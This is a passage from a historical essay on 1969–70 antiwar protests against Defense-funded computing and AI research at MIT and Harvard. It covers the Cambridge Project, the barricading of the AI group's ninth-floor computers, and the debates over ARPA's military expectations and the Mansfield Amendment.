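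The next morning about 375 people blocked the entrances to the Instrumentation Laboratory building where MIRV research took place. Jerome Lettvin, the neurophysiologist who had been due to speak on computers in March, begged them in tears to leave, since they had already closed the building. Between 200 and 300 police then cleared the street with clubs and dogs. In *Police Rout NAC Pickets In Protest at M. I. T. Lab*, Sternhell reports 15 minor injuries and one arrest, and describes some Boston officers clubbing retreating protesters. Associate Provost Paul Gray said that the city of Cambridge, not MIT, had sent the police into action.

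On November 6, Gray read out a rule that Wiesner had approved for the campus. MIT would tolerate peaceful protest. If demonstrators obstructed its "normal functioning", MIT students would face discipline and outsiders trespass charges, and if they became violent, MIT would call the police. That afternoon, 200 to 300 people blocked the corridor outside Johnson's office for several hours. Wiesner read them a warning through a bullhorn, and they chanted back at him.

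Jacobs (1969), in *200 NAC Protestors Stage Obstructive M. I. T. Sit-In*, reports that Gray thought the protest had not affected MIT's normal operation because the staff were working elsewhere. Gray also said that the MIT students involved would face discipline, although Wiesner's rule allowed discipline only for obstructing normal functioning. Gray estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of NAC were outsiders, so MIT could discipline only a minority of the group.

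### Discipline and the occupation of Johnson's office

In December MIT punished four students for their part in the November protests, expelling one of them, student body president Mike Albert. On January 15, 1970, about 50 people broke into Johnson's office with a battering ram and demanded amnesty. They left the following night, before MIT could serve them with a permanent injunction against occupying its offices. MIT administrators accused them of vandalism and of stealing and publishing university files.

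Afterwards the protesters called for an end to war research in general, but their list of demands reported in The Harvard Crimson did not mention the Cambridge Project. It was mainly about the punishments, MIT's treatment of campus workers, and a strike at General Electric.

Prosecutors charged 29 people with trespass, including the humanities professor Louis Kampf and 16 MIT students, who also faced university discipline. Each defendant faced up to 30 days in jail and a $100 fine. Three students eventually served prison sentences, according to an activists' reading list, *Noam Chomsky, War Research and Student Protests at MIT, 1967-1972*, which cites *The Tech*.

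### Harvard stays out and the project continues

Harvard nearly joined the Cambridge Project without asking its professors. In secret votes, a subcommittee backed joining 5–3 and its parent committee agreed 11–8. In December the subcommittee's chairman announced the result to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences for information only. Magalif (1969) reported in *Faculty Had to Fight to Discuss Defense-Tied Cambridge Project* that several professors objected and President Nathan Pusey agreed to wait for a debate.

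A new law had meanwhile made the project harder to defend. From the next fiscal year, Congress would allow the Defense Department to pay only for research with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". The project's supporters at Harvard had been calling it basic research, which now cast doubt on whether its funding was legal. John Womack, a historian on the subcommittee, warned that Harvard might be helping the Pentagon to evade the law by joining the project. Klensin recalls that ARPA projects responded by changing how they explained their work more than the work itself.

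On January 6, 1970, the psychologist Edwin Newman, who chaired the Harvard participants, withdrew the request for official membership, and in return two opponents dropped a resolution against it. Lennihan later wrote that the Faculty had voted to stay out, but Magalif's *Harvard Rejects Alliance With Cambridge Project* describes this agreement and no vote. Anthony Oettinger, a Harvard linguist and applied mathematician, called the agreement "an obscene deal". He thought Harvard was giving up its influence over questions such as privacy and leaving them to MIT or the Pentagon.

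In February the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that no member of Harvard should have any connection with the project. The Faculty overwhelmingly defeated the proposal, Magalif reports in *Faculty Refuses To Exclude Cam*. The chemist Frank Westheimer, who had voted against official membership, said it came close to political control of research. More than 30 Harvard professors were already taking part, compared with about 20 from MIT.

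The Harvard campaign stopped an official partnership but not the research. In 1971 the Defense Department was still paying about $1.5 million a year, roughly the amount of the first grant. About 60 professors from Harvard and MIT worked on the Cambridge Project or advised it in 1970–71, and many of its programs were ready to distribute to researchers elsewhere, according to MIT. Lennihan wrote that most people who remembered the project did not know it still existed.

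## The march on Technology Square and the researchers' answers

NAC's list of seven projects left out Project MAC and the AI group. But around the same time, a much smaller group of protesters planned to march on 545 Technology Square and finish with a rally on the ninth floor, among the AI group's computers. They wanted to show that everyone who worked there was a puppet of the Defense Department.

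### Steel doors on the ninth floor

Russell Noftsker, the AI group's administrator, heard about the plan and feared that members of the Weather Underground, a militant offshoot of SDS, would try to blow up the computer. He replaced the glass in the doors between the lift lobby and the machine room with steel plates, and covered the plates with wood so that the place would look less like a fortress. He installed half-inch bulletproof plastic beside the doors so that people inside could see who was there before they drew the bolts. He also had heavy hinges bolted to the walls in case anyone tried to take a door off.

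For several days before the march, only people on an approved list could officially come in. On the day, Noftsker handed out about 40 cheap cameras and asked staff who left the protected area to photograph the demonstrators. Some programmers rigged the lifts so that they would not go straight to the ninth floor. Noftsker took other precautions, possibly with the help of government agencies, but he still refused to describe them a decade after the war.

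By his estimate, 20 or 30 protesters turned up. They stayed outside the laboratory for a while and then left without damaging anything.

All of this comes from interviews a journalist conducted with Noftsker and his colleagues many years later. The only estimate of the crowd's size is from the man who had barricaded the doors. It isn't clear whether the protesters reached the ninth floor or stayed in the street. The steel plates may not have made any difference, since the protesters had planned a rally and apparently never tried to force their way in.

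The AI group's programmers, who called themselves hackers, disliked locks of any kind. Their time-sharing system had no passwords, and any user could open or delete anyone else's files, or switch to another person's terminal and watch them work. The reasoning, Chiou and colleagues explain, was that no self-respecting programmer would bother to break in if it was trivially easy. Some of the hackers had said they would never work in a place that had locks. After the march, Noftsker's entry list disappeared, but the hackers stayed even though the locks remained.

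### When did the march take place?

The interviews give no exact date. They suggest 1968 or 1969, but that is doubtful because they also mention that Richard Greenblatt, a leading hacker, set up telephone lines for the National Strike Information Center at Brandeis University. Students started that center in May 1970, after American troops entered Cambodia.

The November Actions of 1969 are one possible occasion for the march on Technology Square. The Harvard Crimson (1969) reported that Weathermen joined the November 4 march and agreed to accept the majority's decisions, although they usually preferred more militant action. So Noftsker had some reason to worry about them. But that march had about 1,000 people and went to the Center for International Studies.

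Another possibility is April 15, 1970, when NAC led a march from Boston Common in support of Bobby Seale, a Black Panther leader facing trial. The organisers had originally announced that the march would end at Tech Square, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Word From the Soundtruck*. Hundreds of police and spectators lined the route there. Some marchers threw rocks through the windows of "Tech buildings", and the organisers used their sound truck to urge them to ignore MIT and keep going to Harvard Square. Epps reports in *Rioting Devastates Harvard Square; Windows Smashed, Scores Injured* that the crowd there grew from 1,500 to nearly 3,000, set fire to two buildings and fought the police for more than four hours.

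This was probably a different event. The difference between 1,500 people and 30 is too large to be a nervous administrator's mistake, and the April marchers passed through without stopping. The newspaper may not have meant the office complex, since "Tech" was a common name for MIT. It also describes the crowd walking along Massachusetts Avenue, but Technology Square lay between Broadway and Main Street.

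### Attacks on computers elsewhere

Noftsker's fear of sabotage had some basis. In February 1969 an occupation of the computer centre at Sir George Williams University in Montreal ended in a fire and the destruction of the computers. The students were protesting against the university's handling of racism complaints.

The best-known American attacks came later. In 1970 activists destroyed a mainframe at the University of Wisconsin during an occupation, and protesters almost blew one up with napalm at New York University, according to an article excerpted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *A certain danger lurks there*. The New York attempt, in May, came too late to explain Noftsker's steel plates if the march was in 1969 or even April 1970, but it may help explain why the locks stayed.

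Protesters at other universities often chose computers for tactical reasons. A computer was very expensive, the university needed it for administration and research, and officials would hesitate to send police into the room. The New York occupiers, for example, demanded $100,000 towards bail for a jailed Black Panther. The Tech Square marchers, by contrast, objected to the laboratory itself.

### Did Tech Square's computers help to run the war?

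Brian Harvey worked with the hackers and also organised antiwar demonstrations. He reported back from meetings that the protesters had a low opinion of the AI group. Some believed that computers at Tech Square were helping to run the war. When Harvey told them this was untrue, they didn't believe him and were angry that he had tried to persuade them.

They had reasons to be suspicious of the building. The CIA rented a third-floor office under the name R.K. Starling Associates, according to MIT News' *MIT leaves behind a rich history in Tech Square*. People upstairs joked about it, and someone put up a hallway sign for "Intelligence" with arrows pointing to "Central" one way and "Artificial" the other. But the offices were rented commercial space, with IBM and Polaroid among the tenants at various times. Few undergraduates ever went inside, so most of the students who heard the rumour had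 probably never seen the laboratory.

*Project CAM Exposed*, the pamphlet against the Cambridge Project, also made a more specific claim, that the military already had a terminal in Washington connected to Project MAC. Elsewhere it placed the terminal in the Pentagon. This was almost certainly true. Robert Taylor, who ran ARPA's computing office from 1966 to 1969, later described having three terminals in his Pentagon office, one of them connected to MIT. The nuisance of using three separate machines helped give him the idea for the ARPANET, the computer network that the pamphlet warned about. But Taylor described using the terminals as a research manager, to keep in touch with projects he paid for, and the pamphlet offered no evidence that anyone had used the MIT connection to direct military operations.

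Harvey was probably right about his own laboratory. The AI group's computer had no passwords, and a visiting teenager could read every file on it, so it would have been a very strange choice for bombing plans.

The protesters' charge is harder to reject completely for Project MAC's other computers, because they had supported ComCom, Pool's study of how information spread in the Soviet Union, China and other countries. According to the proposal quoted in the pamphlet, the study's simulations had shown that short-wave radio made the Soviet Union "totally permeable to important information". The proposal suggested studying the effect of jamming next. This research could help the government plan its propaganda, as the protesters said, but that is very different from running the war in Vietnam.

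### What ARPA expected for its money

The protesters had a much better case when they argued that ARPA expected military benefits from open research. They pointed out that computer vision research could make bombing more accurate even if the researcher had no interest in weapons.

Greenblatt answered that the money came from the Defense Department but the work was not military. Most of his colleagues similarly said that ARPA had never asked them for a specific military application. This was largely true. Taylor later admitted that he had moved money from projects with a military mission to pure computer science. ARPA's money had even supported Peter Samson's program for planning a trip around the New York subway. According to *Computing, research, and war* (Beusmans and Wieckert, 1989), the military first tried to connect AI research to specific objectives and products in the 1980s, when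 it began the $600 million Strategic Computing Program.

But a sponsor can expect a benefit without specifying it in advance. In the Cambridge Project proposal, MIT reminded ARPA that its support for time-sharing had brought "great benefits to both DoD and other users of computers". Licklider led both projects, so it's hard to see how his colleagues at Project MAC could deny that the work had any military value while he was using that value to ask for more money.

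A later set of notes on AI funding, preserved by SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, lists accomplishments due largely to AI research that the Defense Department was using. The first is time-sharing, which the notes credit with creating an industry of 200 companies and describe as adopted by many Defense Department organisations. The notes were evidently meant to defend AI's budget and may exaggerate, but the general claim about time-sharing is believable. By then the military was using Project MAC's most successful technology, as the protesters had predicted, though more for office work and programming than for bombing.

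Minsky saw no need to apologise for the military connection. He preferred the Defense Department to a civilian sponsor such as the Commerce or Education Department, because he thought civilian funding would lead to "thought control". He argued that military officials were open about what they wanted, so researchers didn't face subtle pressure. He also thought ARPA was a special case, because it believed the country needed people who were good at defence technology in case it ever had to use them.

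Minsky had a point about civilian agencies, as the Berkeley mathematician's delayed grant had shown. But his description of ARPA largely supports the protesters' argument. If ARPA was paying to build up a supply of people with military skills, then training a student in AI served its purpose even if that student never worked on a weapon. And his point about pressure held only as long as ARPA continued to leave the laboratory alone.

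People at Stanford had the same argument, and defenders of military-funded research said that the Pentagon chose projects only for their scientific merit. *Department of Defense R&D in the University* points out that this defense kept the debate on the morality of particular researchers and laboratories, and away from the effect of the funding on science and universities as a whole. It examined every Defense Department contract at Stanford on February 9, 1971, and found 96 for research, worth $12.6 million, and 15 for development, worth $1.5 million. If Greenblatt's answer excused all research with no specific military application, it could excuse most of the Pentagon's spending at a university like Stanford.

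### Sympathisers and dissenters

Many of the hackers opposed the war. Greenblatt had gone to a protest march in New Haven and helped the strike centre. But nearly all knew that ARPA's funding made their way of life possible, and very few called it dirty money.

Not every radical regarded the AI group as an enemy, either. Hal Abelson, later a well-known MIT computer scientist, was a new and underpaid graduate student when he wandered into the president's office during a sit-in against war research, probably the occupation of January 1970. There he met an SDS member he knew from high school. When Abelson mentioned that he needed a job, his friend suggested the AI laboratory, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *OCW Instructor Profile* (2013). We can't infer from one friend's suggestion what SDS as a whole thought of the laboratory.

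The fullest criticism from computer scientists came after the protests. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had sponsored the March 4 stoppage, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. The hackers mostly remembered the book for its unflattering portrait of "compulsive programmers" who worked until they nearly dropped, and several were sure he meant them. But Weizenbaum also wrote about military funding. He described ARPA's speech recognition programme, which the Navy hoped to use to control ships by voice, as a step towards an automated battlefield, and he saw no reason to advise his students to help. This was a stronger argument than the rumours about Tech Square because he began with the sponsor's goal and asked whether researchers should share it.

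Around 1970, Terry Winograd wrote one of the AI group's most famous programs, which followed English instructions to move blocks in a simulated world. In the early 1980s, by then a professor at Stanford, he helped found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which opposed relying on computers to control nuclear weapons.

### The AI group leaves Project MAC

The AI group became a separate laboratory in 1970, at about the time of the protests, but the protests probably had nothing to do with it. Chiou and colleagues, who interviewed several of the people involved and used MIT's archives, found that no single event caused the split. They attribute it to disagreements over space, money, management and the purpose of the research.

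The two sides already worked in opposite corners of the ninth floor. In 1970 Minsky complained to Licklider's assistant that another Project MAC group had secured large areas before it needed them, while the AI group faced "self-inundation and collapse of our computer facility". Multics was also using a lot of money that the AI researchers wanted. In a memo to Licklider, Minsky threatened to ask ARPA to separate the AI group and its funds from Project MAC if they could not agree.

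That threat makes it very unlikely that the AI group left to distance itself from the Pentagon. Minsky and Papert wanted a more direct relationship with their military sponsor. ARPA usually gave a large sum to a laboratory and let the director divide it up, so with a laboratory of their own they could apply to ARPA themselves and be certain that the money would go to AI. Patrick Winston, then a graduate student, said that he and the other students hardly noticed the change and that "nothing really changed".

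### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA's later terms

Congress was more likely than the marchers to change how ARPA treated AI. The law that embarrassed the Cambridge Project's supporters became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, a critic of the war. It required military-funded research to have a direct connection to a specific military function. Like SACC, Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for research with no clear military purpose.

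Congress weakened the requirement within a year, so that the Secretary of Defense only had to believe that the research had a potential relationship to a military function. Almost any work on computers could meet that test.

The AI laboratory kept its ARPA funding. Minsky and Papert's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973) acknowledged the agency's support under a contract whose number dates it to 1970, the year the laboratory became independent. The Office of Naval Research was still supervising the contract.

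ARPA gradually became more demanding. Skinner (2012), in *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980*, connects the pressure on AI funding to the doubts about defence spending that followed the failure in Vietnam. She also describes George Heilmeier, who became ARPA's director in 1975, as a mediator between Pentagon officials and researchers who wanted to follow their own interests. He took over about five years after the Mansfield Amendment, so it is hard to blame the amendment alone for the change. The law gave officials a reason to ask about military relevance, but Heilmeier and his colleagues decided how hard to press researchers about it.

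By 1975 ARPA's leadership was pressing quite hard. Notes in the Stanford archive record its instructions to draw up a detailed plan for AI and do more work on applications, without any increase in ARPA's AI budget. Researchers were also supposed to persuade other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. That August an ARPA official told John McCarthy, who had started MIT's AI group with Minsky, that headquarters was unwilling to spend so much on his work on formal reasoning. In the message, also preserved by SAILDART (1975), the official wrote that understanding mathematical proofs had "small bearing on tangible Defense problems". The official sent a copy to Licklider, who had returned to ARPA.
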